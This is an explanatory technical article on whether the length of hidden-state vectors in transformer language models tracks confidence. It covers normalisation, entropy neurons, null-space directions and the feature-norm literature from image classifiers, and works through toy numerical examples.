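# Hidden-state norm as a confidence proxy in transformer language models: evidence, mechanisms and confounds

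## What is a hidden-state norm, and what counts as confidence?

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer to predict the next token. This list is a vector, and the hidden-state norm is its geometric length.

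Some researchers have proposed using the norm, or length, of a hidden-state vector as a proxy for a model's confidence or for what it has learned. The norm takes very little computation, but it is easy to misread because a model produces hundreds of these vectors for even a short sentence, and because people use "confidence" to mean several things that do not always occur together.

### One token through the model

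When a language model processes the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it looks up an embedding for the last token, "of". This embedding is a learned vector that serves as the token's first hidden state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers throughout.

Each layer contains two sublayers. Attention brings in information from the current token and the tokens before it. The feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what was already there, so that with h for the hidden state a layer does the following:

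h ← h + attention(rescaled h, for this token and all earlier ones)

h ← h + MLP(rescaled h)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account of transformers on this running sum, usually called the residual stream. Every sublayer reads from it and writes to it, and the hidden state after any layer is the embedding plus all the updates so far.

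Most current language models are pre-norm, meaning that each sublayer receives a copy of the running sum rescaled to a standard size. LayerNorm or RMSNorm usually does the rescaling, and LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. The running sum itself is not rescaled, so its length can change from layer to layer.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, this step turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*). The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities that sum to 1. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12.

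The model makes such a prediction at every position, but only the one at "of" determines how the sentence continues. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. The model appends the token it picks to the text and runs again.

### Measuring the length

The norm here is the Euclidean (L2) norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the vector (3, −4, 12), the squares are 9, 16 and 144, which sum to 169, so the norm is 13.

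A toy residual stream shows how the norm changes as layers add updates. Suppose the embedding is (1, 0, 2), attention adds (2, −1, 4) and the MLP adds (0, −3, 6). The sum is again (3, −4, 12), and the norm grows from about 2.2 to 6.8 to 13 because the updates point in roughly the same direction. If the next update were (−3, 4, −6), the norm would drop to 6. A single large entry can also largely determine the norm. In (3, −4, 12), the entry 12 supplies 85 per cent of the squared length.

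A sentence doesn't have a single hidden-state norm. If each word of the Obama prompt is one token, a 32-layer model produces 256 hidden states for it, one per token per layer, so researchers must choose which ones to use and how to combine their norms. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) uses the tokens of the person's name. At each layer, it averages the norms over those tokens, then over all questions in a group, and divides the result by the corresponding average for questions the model answered correctly. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024), which studies hidden states more generally, reads only the last token of a name, because attention in the early layers merges the parts of the name there. To study the model's next-word prediction, the natural choice is the last position of the whole input.

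When a model generates text, the norm can be measured in still more ways. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, compare a model that writes out its reasoning with the same model answering directly. One plot shows the norm at a single layer for each token; others show the norm at each layer, averaged over the tokens of a response.

The average norm of a set of vectors is larger than the norm of their average whenever the vectors point in different directions, as the vectors for different tokens usually do. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have norm 5, so their average norm is 5, but their average is (3, 0), which has norm 3. Zhang and colleagues plot average norms, while the theorem in their paper concerns the squared norms of average vectors.

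The measurements of interest are taken before the final rescaling, because that step removes most of the variation that a confidence signal would need. The norm of a hidden state also differs from the norm of a single update, and the two can behave quite differently. Cheang and colleagues report both the norm of the name's hidden state and the norm of what attention writes from the name into the last position.

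### Three meanings of confidence

The first possible meaning of confidence is next-token certainty, or how far the model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. It depends only on the softmax output, so one can measure it without knowing the right answer. The simplest measure is the probability of the most likely token, called the top probability. The other common measure is output entropy, which uses the whole distribution. It is the sum of −p · log p over all tokens, where p is each token's probability.

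If there are two possible tokens, each with probability 0.5, the entropy in base 2 is 1 bit, the maximum for two tokens. At 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to about 0.47 bits, and at 1 and 0 it is zero. Low entropy therefore means high certainty, which makes the sign of a correlation with entropy easy to misread. Distributions with the same top probability can also have different entropies. If one token has probability 0.5 and a thousand others share the rest equally, the top probability is the same as in the even two-token case, but the entropy is about 6 bits.

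A model can have the answer and still produce a spread-out distribution, because the same answer can be written with different tokens. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10" in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. If a model splits its probability between these two, its entropy is high at that point even though both options give the same price.

In its second meaning, confidence is the probability that the model's own answer is correct, the definition used by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. Measuring it requires a correct reference answer and a rule for comparing the model's answer with it. Exact match would mark "$0.10" wrong if the reference is "10 cents", while a rule that compares meaning would accept it. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave this rule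 implicit and then compare results across different rules. Cheang and colleagues state their rule. A program extracts the name or date from the output and checks it against the reference, and where that fails, a second language model judges the answer.

Finally, familiarity is whether a person, film or city appeared often enough in training for the model to have learned about it. Researchers rarely have the training text to count mentions in, so they use stand-ins. Cheang and colleagues use the average number of monthly Wikipedia page views. Ferrando and colleagues ask the model about several attributes of each entity. They count the entity as known if the model gets at least two right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the rest. They acknowledge that a model may guess some attributes of an entity it knows nothing about, or know an entity but miss the particular facts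 they ask for. Their test relies on correctness, but over several questions, so it still describes the entity rather than any single answer.

Cheang and colleagues give "Chicago" as a hallucinated completion of the Obama sentence, fluent but false (Obama was born in Honolulu). They attribute the error to the name and the city often occurring together in training text, an association the model uses just as it would a true one. Such an answer can score high on familiarity and next-token certainty and still be wrong. They contrast it with "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", where a model that has learned nothing about the person might guess "Portland". A signal for familiarity should separate these two errors, while a signal for correctness should flag both.

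A model's wrong answers can also differ in certainty even when it knows the correct one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) check whether a model consistently answers a question correctly when asked directly, then look for rewordings that make it fail. Some of these failures have low certainty, which they call hesitation, and others have high certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) also examine high-certainty errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. So even a perfect measure of what a model has learned would not be enough to predict whether its next answer is right.

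### How to score a signal

Testing a norm against any of these requires a measure of how closely the two are related. When the outcome is yes or no, as with correctness, the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three correct answers have norms of 10, 12 and 15, and two wrong answers have norms of 9 and 13. The correct answer has the larger norm in four of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

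An AUROC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the signal runs in the opposite direction. If correct answers had smaller norms, flipping the sign would give a working detector. But one has to know the direction beforehand, so a signal whose direction changes between models or tasks is not much use. AUROC also measures only how well scores rank answers. Turning a norm of 13 into a probability requires calibration, which matches scores to observed frequencies.

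When the outcome is a quantity, such as entropy, researchers report a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Spearman's uses the ranks of the values instead, so it detects any consistently rising or falling relation. Zhang and colleagues use Spearman's to compare norms with output entropy. Higher entropy means less certainty, so a positive correlation between norm and entropy means that longer vectors go with less certainty. The correlation can differ depending on whether it is computed across tokens in a text, answers to different questions or layers of one model.

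A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect". It learns a weight for each of the thousands of entries in the hidden state. The norm has no weights to learn and does not depend on the vector's direction. A successful probe therefore shows that the hidden state holds some information about the label, but not that its length does.

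### Why look at the length at all?

Much of the norm's appeal is that it needs only one forward pass, with no labels or sampling. Liang and colleagues point out that methods that compare the meanings of several answers have to sample those answers, while probes need labelled data and training. Their experiments sample 20 answers per question for the first kind of method. Such repetition takes a lot of computation in a product that serves many users, so *Trust in One Round* (2026) calls for a confidence signal from a single pass through the model. Zhang and colleagues add that the norm belongs to the model itself, whereas the sparse autoencoders they compare it with (small networks that rewrite hidden states as sums of a few interpretable directions) must be trained separately for every model.

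The norm takes little compute, but so does output entropy, which needs only the output probabilities rather than access to the model's internals. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) sets a sensible standard for correctness by testing what hidden states add to answer length and token confidence (the log-probability of the sampled tokens), both of which are available without them. A norm that only repeats either signal adds little. It would be more useful if it provided information that the probabilities miss, or provided it earlier, for instance at the person's name, before the model has written any answer.

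There are two opposite ideas about what the hidden-state norm might reveal. One is that a larger norm means the model is more confident. Cheang and colleagues start from the hypothesis that entities which appear more often in training produce hidden states with larger norms, so a small norm at a name would suggest that the model has little information about that entity.

The other idea is that a larger norm means less confidence. Stolfo and colleagues study entropy neurons, which are units in the last layer that increase the hidden state's norm while barely changing which token ranks first. In their account, the final rescaling then shrinks the logits, which spreads out the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also associate large norms with high-entropy tokens, though they interpret these as steps where the model is reasoning hard.

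The ideas about entities and entropy neurons could both be true, because the first concerns familiarity at the tokens of a name and the second concerns next-token certainty at the end of the forward pass.

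## How can a vector's length affect a prediction that is normalised first?

A pre-norm model rescales the last hidden state to a standard size before it computes any logits, so two final states that point in the same direction give the same prediction, however much their lengths differ. But the length also determines how much the rescaling shrinks each component of the vector. A component with almost no direct effect on the logits can therefore make the model less certain by making the vector longer.

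### What the rescaling removes

For a hidden state x with d entries, the two usual rescaling steps are:

RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / r, where r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − m) / s + β, where m is the mean of the entries and s = √(their variance + ε)

Here γ and β are learned vectors, with one number per entry of x, that stay the same for every input, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In RMSNorm, r is the norm of x divided by √d, so without γ every normalised vector has length √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096.

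Multiplying x by a positive constant α multiplies both its entries and r by α, so α cancels when x is divided by r. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this as RMSNorm(αx) = RMSNorm(x). The same cancellation works for LayerNorm, except that ε makes it very slightly inexact.

LayerNorm also removes any constant added to every entry, because it subtracts the mean. The vectors (4, 2, 0) and (14, 12, 10) therefore give the same LayerNorm output, although their norms are about 4.5 and 21. So the norm after subtracting the mean is a closer match than the raw norm to the quantity that LayerNorm divides by.

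### Length that the output ignores

In a toy model with two tokens, A and B, and hidden states of three entries, the unembedding vector for A is (1, 0, 0) and the one for B is (0, 1, 0). Each logit is the dot product of the rescaled state and the token's unembedding vector, so A's logit is the first entry of the rescaled state and B's is the second. Neither logit uses the third entry. The rescaling gives every state a length of 5, chosen to keep the numbers readable.

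| Final state h | Norm | Logits of A and B after rescaling | p(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 4.47 | 4.47 and 2.24 | 0.90 |
| (8, 4, 0) | 8.94 | 4.47 and 2.24 | 0.90 |
| (4, 2, 6) | 7.48 | 2.67 and 1.34 | 0.79 |
| (8, 2, 0) | 8.25 | 4.85 and 1.21 | 0.97 |

The first two states differ only by a factor of two, which the rescaling cancels. The third has the same first two entries as the first, so before rescaling it favours A over B by the same margin. But its norm is 7.48, so rescaling it to 5 multiplies every entry by 0.67, compared with 1.12 for the first state. As a result, the third state has a smaller gap between the logits than the first (1.34 instead of 2.24), a lower p(A) (0.79 instead of 0.90) and a higher entropy (0.74 bits instead of 0.46).

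A still ranks first, and would do so however large the third entry became, although p(A) would fall towards 0.5. The extra component divides every logit by the ratio of the new length to the old one, which is 1.67 here. Raising a language model's temperature has the same effect, because that setting divides all the logits before the softmax. But here the hidden state sets the temperature, so it can change from one token to the next. It can also go down. If a later component wrote (0, 0, −6) into the third state, the norm would drop back to 4.47 and p(A) would return to its earlier value.

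Whether added length lowers certainty depends on its direction. In the last row of the table, the state (8, 2, 0) is longer than (4, 2, 6) but gives a more certain prediction, because its extra length is in a direction that raises A's logit.

### Stretching a state partway through the model

Multiplying a state by a constant leaves the prediction unchanged only after the last layer. Earlier in the model, it changes the prediction because each sublayer computes its update from a normalised copy of the state but adds that update to the original.

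Suppose an MLP computes an update u from the normalised copy of a state h. Scaling h by α > 0 leaves the normalised copy unchanged, so u is unchanged too. The sum becomes αh + u, which has the same direction as h + u/α. Doubling the length of the state therefore halves the weight of the next update relative to everything already in the state.

In the toy model, suppose h is (4, 2, 0) and the last MLP responds to that direction by adding (0, 3, 0). The sum is (4, 5, 0), and the model predicts B with probability 0.69. If h is twice as long, the sum is (8, 7, 0) and the model predicts A with probability 0.62. If h is half as long, the sum is (2, 4, 0) and the probability of B is 0.90. The MLP's normalised input and its output are the same in all three cases. In a deeper model, later sublayers would also read a state pointing in a new direction, so their updates would change as well.

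In a pre-norm model, scaling up the hidden state at one token, such as a person's name, does not directly increase its influence on later tokens. In the equations in Qasim and colleagues, attention uses rescaled states to compute both the scores that decide how much one token attends to another and the content that token receives, so scaling up the state at the name changes neither in the next attention step. Any effect has to come later, through the changed balance at the name between the existing state and what each layer adds to it.

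*LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) describes a related effect in models that apply the same block repeatedly. LayerNorm makes the block less sensitive to changes in its input when the state is larger, because a perpendicular change of fixed size turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, either scaled middle-layer states up or down or rotated them in a random direction, matching the two changes so that each moved the vector by the same distance. They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a 24-layer LayerNorm model, and intervened at layers 8 to 15, where norms typically run from 15 to 25. They then measured the next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

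When the states were displaced by a distance of 1, scaling raised the loss by 0.009 and rotation raised it by 0.368, from a baseline of 4.107. At a distance of 5, the increases were 0.70 and 3.76. Small changes in length barely affected the loss, as one would expect if the next sublayer responds only to direction. Larger changes raised it more, and their effect on the states grew over the layers. Scaling that displaced the states by 5 at layer 8 left them 38.9 away from their normal values at the final layer, compared with 123.8 for rotation.

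Vardhan and Teja also found a task where scaling did more harm than rotation. They checked whether the model gave more probability to "The dogs run" than to "The dogs runs", over 200 such pairs. Accuracy was 89.5 per cent without intervention, 87.9 per cent after rotations of distance 5 and 69.1 per cent after scaling of the same distance. They conclude that length controls how intensively the model processes fine grammatical distinctions. One grammatical test is weak support for that conclusion, and they found different patterns in models that use RMSNorm. Their largest distances are also hard to interpret as changes of length, since shortening a vector of length 15 by 20 reverses its direction. Their results do show that the length of a middle-layer state affects the output, but neither of their measures isolates next-token certainty.

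### Neurons that mostly add length

The toy example shows that a model could lower its certainty by lengthening the final state in a direction that the unembedding ignores. Some models do this through their entropy neurons.

A neuron is one entry of the vector that an MLP computes internally. When its activation is n, it adds n·w to the hidden state, where w is a fixed list of output weights learned in training, so it can move the state only along one line. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If a neuron has large output weights but almost no effect on the logits, the penalty should have shrunk those weights unless they did something useful.

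Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found such a neuron in a model of GPT-2 Medium size by examining the neurons with the largest weights. Most of these responded only to the beginning-of-text token, but the effect of one, in the last layer, varied less across the logits than that of any other neuron in the model. The researchers fixed its activation at increasingly high values and did the same to 20 random neurons for comparison. As the neuron's activation increased, the denominator of the final LayerNorm rose steeply, the entropy of the output rose with it, and the rank of the true next token hardly changed. The name "entropy neuron" comes from this work.

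They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction. Raising its activation lowered the denominator and the entropy, like the (0, 0, −6) update in the toy model. But in some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. They cautioned that forcing a neuron to artificial values doesn't show that the model uses it this way on its own.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this on ordinary text, beginning with GPT-2 Small. To find the neurons, they multiplied each last-layer neuron's output weights by the unembedding to get its effect on each logit. They then divided out the vectors' lengths and took the variance across tokens. A low variance means the neuron changes all the logits by about the same amount. An equal change to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. They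 chose six neurons with large weights and very low variance as test cases.

All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively to directions of the hidden state that the unembedding maps almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix down into perpendicular input directions and a factor for how much the matrix stretches each one. From about the 755th of the 768 directions onward, the factors drop almost to zero, even though the unembedding has far more outputs than inputs and so need not lose any direction. Stolfo and colleagues call these last dozen or so directions the effective null space of the unembedding. These directions play the same role as the third entry in the toy model.

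It is less clear why training would leave such a space unused. They suggest that dropout may be the cause, because it randomly sets entries to zero during training and so rewards the model for storing information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had generally smaller stretching factors, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. This makes the explanation plausible, but one pair of models is not enough to confirm it.

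### Freezing the denominator

If entropy neurons work by changing the length, their effect should mostly vanish when the final LayerNorm's denominator is held fixed. In the toy model, suppose a neuron wrote the 6 in (4, 2, 6) and writes 0 on average. Replacing the 6 with 0 raises p(A) from 0.79 to 0.90. If we make the same replacement but keep the old rescaling factor of 0.67, the logits stay at 2.67 and 1.34 and p(A) stays at 0.79, so the neuron's whole effect on p(A) comes from the rescaling.

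Stolfo and colleagues tested this on 25,600 tokens of web text by replacing each neuron's activation with its mean (mean ablation) and recording the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation with the LayerNorm denominator held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two changes were about the same size. For the entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the denominator held fixed, in some cases a small fraction of the full effect.

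One minus the ratio of the two gives the share of a neuron's effect that passes through the rescaling. That share was around 80 per cent in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect takes some other route. Results for GPT-2 Medium were broadly consistent. The mechanism doesn't need LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, since LLaMA2 7B uses RMSNorm, which omits that step.

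In all these tests, "confidence" means next-token certainty at the position that makes the prediction. When an entropy-raising neuron is more active, the final state is longer and the prediction is less certain, which is the same direction as in the toy model.

Lowering its certainty can help a model because the loss from a wrong prediction is much larger when the model is certain of it. Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer. When they stopped its activation from rising above its mean, the loss fell slightly at tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose sharply at some tokens it had got confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continued differently, and the neuron had reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.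 These neurons therefore lower certainty on both right and wrong predictions, which reduces the loss on balance. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging.

### Repeated text

A model has most reason to be certain when text repeats, because it can predict much of a passage's second appearance by copying the first. Induction heads do this copying. They are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it.

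Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages, repeated each one once and ran GPT-2 Small on the result. In the second half, the loss and entropy fell a great deal, as expected, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. They then limited each neuron in the second half to its mean activation from the first half. For neuron 2378, this lowered the entropy by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. For two of the other neurons, the same intervention slightly raised the entropy, so the six don't all change entropy in the same direction.

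The effect is weaker in natural text. In 1,000 web passages that happened to repeat a six-token sequence, restricting neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20 per cent. Neuron 2870 was active mainly on the first few tokens of a repeat. Lower confidence makes sense there, because a text that has mentioned "Mr. Smith" may later mention a different "Mr."

To test whether induction heads drive the neurons, the researchers switched heads off by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Switching off the most important induction head cut the mean activation of neuron 2378 from about 9 to about 4, and switching off two more as well brought it close to its level on unrepeated text. When the researchers instead replaced the most important head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a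 signal that the text is repeating, whatever the words are. For most of the entropy neurons, this signal arrives from the induction heads indirectly, apparently through MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in the last layer.

Induction heads copy from the context, so *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help regulate that copying when the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

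### Removing LayerNorm

A blunter test than freezing the denominator for one neuron at a time is to take a model that works without LayerNorm and check whether its entropy neurons still have any effect. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

*Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaces the input-dependent denominator of each LayerNorm with a fixed number, the average denominator over many tokens. Replacing them all at once ruins the model, so the method replaces one at a time and trains the model a little between replacements, with an extra penalty that encourages similar state sizes across tokens. On filtered text from the Pile, a large public training corpus, the finished models had losses only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best version that kept LayerNorm. This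 title comes from the ICLR version of the paper and makes a narrower claim than the earlier title.

In the toy model, the change multiplies every state by 1.12, whatever its length. The state (4, 2, 6) now gives logits of 4.47 and 2.24, and p(A) returns to 0.90. A neuron that writes only into the third entry no longer affects the prediction.

Baroni and colleagues found three last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose effect on entropy depended on LayerNorm. They compared the original model with two versions given the same extra training, one with LayerNorm and one without. In all three models, the same neurons stood out for their large weights and even effect on the logits. Ablating all three neurons in the original lowered the entropy by over 3 per cent and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. The effects were similar but smaller in the retrained version with LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm,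 neither the entropy nor the loss changed. The neurons still wrote mostly into directions that the unembedding largely ignores, but the length they added no longer affected the logits.

The middle version shows that extra training alone weakened the neurons somewhat, but that can't account for an effect of zero. The explanation Stolfo and colleagues proposed does account for it. GPT-2 XL is an exception. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating its top three neurons shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. This may be because their selection rule looks for neurons with large weights and effects spread evenly across the logits, and neurons that shorten the state would also meet those criteria.

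The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, the average gap between the model's predicted probability and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. Ablating the top three in the retrained GPT-2 Small with LayerNorm lowered its entropy to that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

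Without rescaling, a longer vector can make the prediction more confident. Doubling the toy state (4, 2, 0) doubles the logits and raises p(A) from 0.90 to 0.99. Nothing limits the size of the logits, which may explain why GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had normal losses on almost all of the unfiltered Pile but losses of up to 5 million on three samples. These samples contained characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the text used for the extra training. Baroni and colleagues attribute the losses to extreme overconfidence.

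### How empty is the null space?

The toy model's unembedding gives the third entry zero weight. In a real model, the corresponding directions have small but nonzero weights, and Xu (2026) found in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that these directions matter more than the size of their weights suggests.

Xu took the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding stretches least in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. In each text, Xu replaced the part of the final state in these directions with its average, holding the rescaling factor fixed so that the change could not act through the state's length. Xu compared the results with those of random changes of the same length. The changes in the weakly stretched directions moved the logits less overall, as expected, but affected the output distribution several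 times as much on average. They replaced the most probable token in 25 to 48 per cent of texts, against 10 to 29 per cent for the random changes.

Because of the softmax, the prediction after "She poured the milk into the" depends mostly on the gaps between the logits of a few candidates, such as "cup" and "glass". A direction can separate those two while having little effect on the other 50,000 tokens. Xu found that the difference between the two leading candidates lies in the weakly stretched directions several times more than expected by chance.

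A small leak of this kind can change the toy example's result. With unembedding vectors of (1, 0, 0.1) for A and (0, 1, −0.1) for B, the state (4, 2, 6) gives p(A) of 0.89, so the leak cancels nearly all the loss of certainty caused by the extra length. Reversing the signs of the third components gives p(A) of 0.63. The extra length still shrinks the logits, but the leak can either widen the gap between A and B or narrow it further.

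Xu's result doesn't contradict the work on entropy neurons, because Xu tested a broader group of weakly stretched directions than Stolfo and colleagues did, and replaced the state's whole component in that group instead of the output of a few neurons. But it undermines the idea that the component in these directions adds only length. It also fits the weaker results for Pythia, where most of the effect of the entropy neurons bypasses the rescaling. When Xu let the rescaling factor adjust as it does in the real model, the change in the output distribution, measured relative to the random changes, was the same or up to 21 per cent larger, so the direct route, which bypasses the rescaling, accounted for most of the effect in those tests.

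### From a few neurons to ordinary inputs

A larger norm reduces next-token certainty through the rescaling. But entropy neurons aren't necessarily the reason one ordinary input has a longer hidden state than another.

The neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied are in the last layer, so a norm measured at any earlier layer doesn't include their output. They therefore can't explain, for example, differences in middle-layer norms at the tokens of a name.

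Other components also change the length at the end of the model. Researchers often estimate an attention head's effect on a logit by assuming that the rescaling factor would stay the same without that head. Baroni and colleagues tested this shortcut in GPT-2 Small. The average error was about half the size of the true effect, and it disappeared in the version without LayerNorm. Attention heads evidently shift the rescaling factor as well. There is no particular reason for their output to lie only in the null space, so the length they add may raise certainty, as in the state (8, 2, 0), or lower it.

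The natural variation in length may also be modest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a small Qwen3 model, the norm before the final RMSNorm had a mean of 1,640 and a standard deviation of 220 (about 13 per cent of the mean) over 784 items. Even if a state one standard deviation above the mean got all its extra length from the null space, its logits would shrink by only 12 per cent. In the toy model, the same shrinkage lowers p(A) from 0.90 to 0.88.

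Differences in certainty between models can also have other sources. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are known to differ in confidence. Both had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and the paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. It compared the neurons' weights but not their activations, so the same neurons may still fire more strongly in one model than in the other. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which change certainty by directly adjusting the logits according to how common each token is.

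The repeated-text experiment complicates using the norm as a measure of certainty. In the second half of those texts, neuron 2378 was more active and GPT-2 Small was more certain. The neuron lowers the model's confidence most when the model is most certain. Longer final states could therefore go with lower entropy across ordinary tokens, even though the length the neuron adds raises the entropy at each one. The ablations can't show whether this happens. Testing it requires measuring the whole norm against output entropy on ordinary text.

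## Why might training give familiar inputs longer vectors?

Entropy neurons are one reason a longer vector might go with less confidence. The idea that a longer vector goes with more confidence comes largely from research on image classifiers. Their hidden layers tend to produce longer vectors for images like the training data than for unfamiliar ones, so the norm in these classifiers is mainly a sign of familiarity. The best-known explanation for this pattern assumes that a vector's length affects the output, but a pre-norm language model normalizes that length away just before the output.

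### How a longer vector lowers the loss

An image classifier turns a picture into a feature vector, the output of its last hidden layer. It then takes the dot product of this vector with one weight vector per class, which gives one logit per class. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) uses the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, to explain why the feature vectors grow. For a feature vector φ, class weights w and correct class c, the loss is:

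L = −w_c · φ + log Σ_j exp(w_j · φ)

This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. To isolate the effect of length, write φ as a length r times a direction u. The derivative with respect to r is then:

dL/dr = Σ_j p_j (w_j · u) − w_c · u

Here p_j is the probability of class j. Per unit of vector length, the first term is the probability-weighted average of the class scores, and the second is the score of the correct class. If the classifier ranks the correct class first, that class scores above the average, so the derivative is negative and a longer vector lowers the loss. If the correct class scores below the average, a shorter vector lowers the loss.

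Suppose classes A and B have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the feature vector is (4, 2). Then p(A) is 0.88. If A is correct, the loss is 0.13, and doubling the vector cuts it to 0.02. If B is correct, the loss is 2.13. Doubling the vector raises it to 4.02, while halving it lowers the loss to 1.31. The gradient toward a shorter vector when B is correct is about seven times as large as the gradient toward a longer one when A is correct.

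A minority of errors can therefore stop the growth. Suppose 80 per cent of the training images that produce this direction are A and 20 per cent are B. The loss is lowest when p(A) is 0.8, which happens at a length of about 3.1. If all the images are A, every increase in length lowers the loss a little further, so the vector keeps growing until weight decay outweighs the gain.

*Open-Set Recognition* tested this with a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. At the start of training, test images from known and unknown classes had feature vectors of similar length. As training went on, the vectors for known classes grew much more. This happened with both 128-dimensional and two-dimensional vectors. Length alone worked well for detecting unknown classes.

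The loss can't fully explain that result, because it acts only on training images, none of which came from an unknown class. *Open-Set Recognition* conjectures that the classifier handles an object from an unknown class much as it handles an ambiguous training image, and ambiguous training images end up with short vectors. If so, an object from an unknown class that closely resembles a known one should still get a long vector.

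### A classifier inside the hidden layer

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) call the cross-entropy argument "not general" in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. When they trained a network with weight decay, its feature vectors became shorter overall, but familiar images still had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones. This result counts against the claim that training must lengthen the vectors, though it is less of a problem for the claim that clear images end up with longer vectors than ambiguous ones.

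Park and colleagues start their own explanation with networks whose neurons output zero or a positive number. For any one image, the final logits of such a network equal some matrix times the activations of a given hidden layer. They replace every entry of that matrix with its sign, +1 or −1, which gives a cruder classifier that scores each class by adding some activations and subtracting the others.

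Park and colleagues treat a hidden layer as a classifier in which each class has a pattern of plus and minus signs, and a class's score is the sum of the activations with those signs applied. If the activations are (3, 0, 2), a class with signs (+, −, +) scores 3 − 0 + 2 = 5, and a class with signs (−, +, +) scores −1. The highest possible score is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, which is 5 here. Park and colleagues prove that if training aligns the active neurons with the plus signs of the correct class, the L1 norm converges to the classifier's top logit. The norm is then a confidence score for that layer. To conclude that unfamiliar images have smaller norms, they still have to assume that the hidden classifier is less confident about them.

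They also trained a ResNet-18, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of label. The norm separated training images from unfamiliar ones when the labels were correct, when every image was its own class, and even when the labels were random. It failed when all images had the same label, which left the network nothing to distinguish. With random labels, however, the separation didn't extend to new images of the same kinds, so the norm had become a sign that the network had seen that particular image. Language models also learn to distinguish between classes, because predicting the next token means treating each token in the vocabulary as a class.

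The plain L1 norm detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10. For a larger network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.58, little better than guessing. Familiar images activated fewer neurons, which reduced their norms. Dividing the norm by the number of active neurons raised the AUROC to 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on ImageNet.

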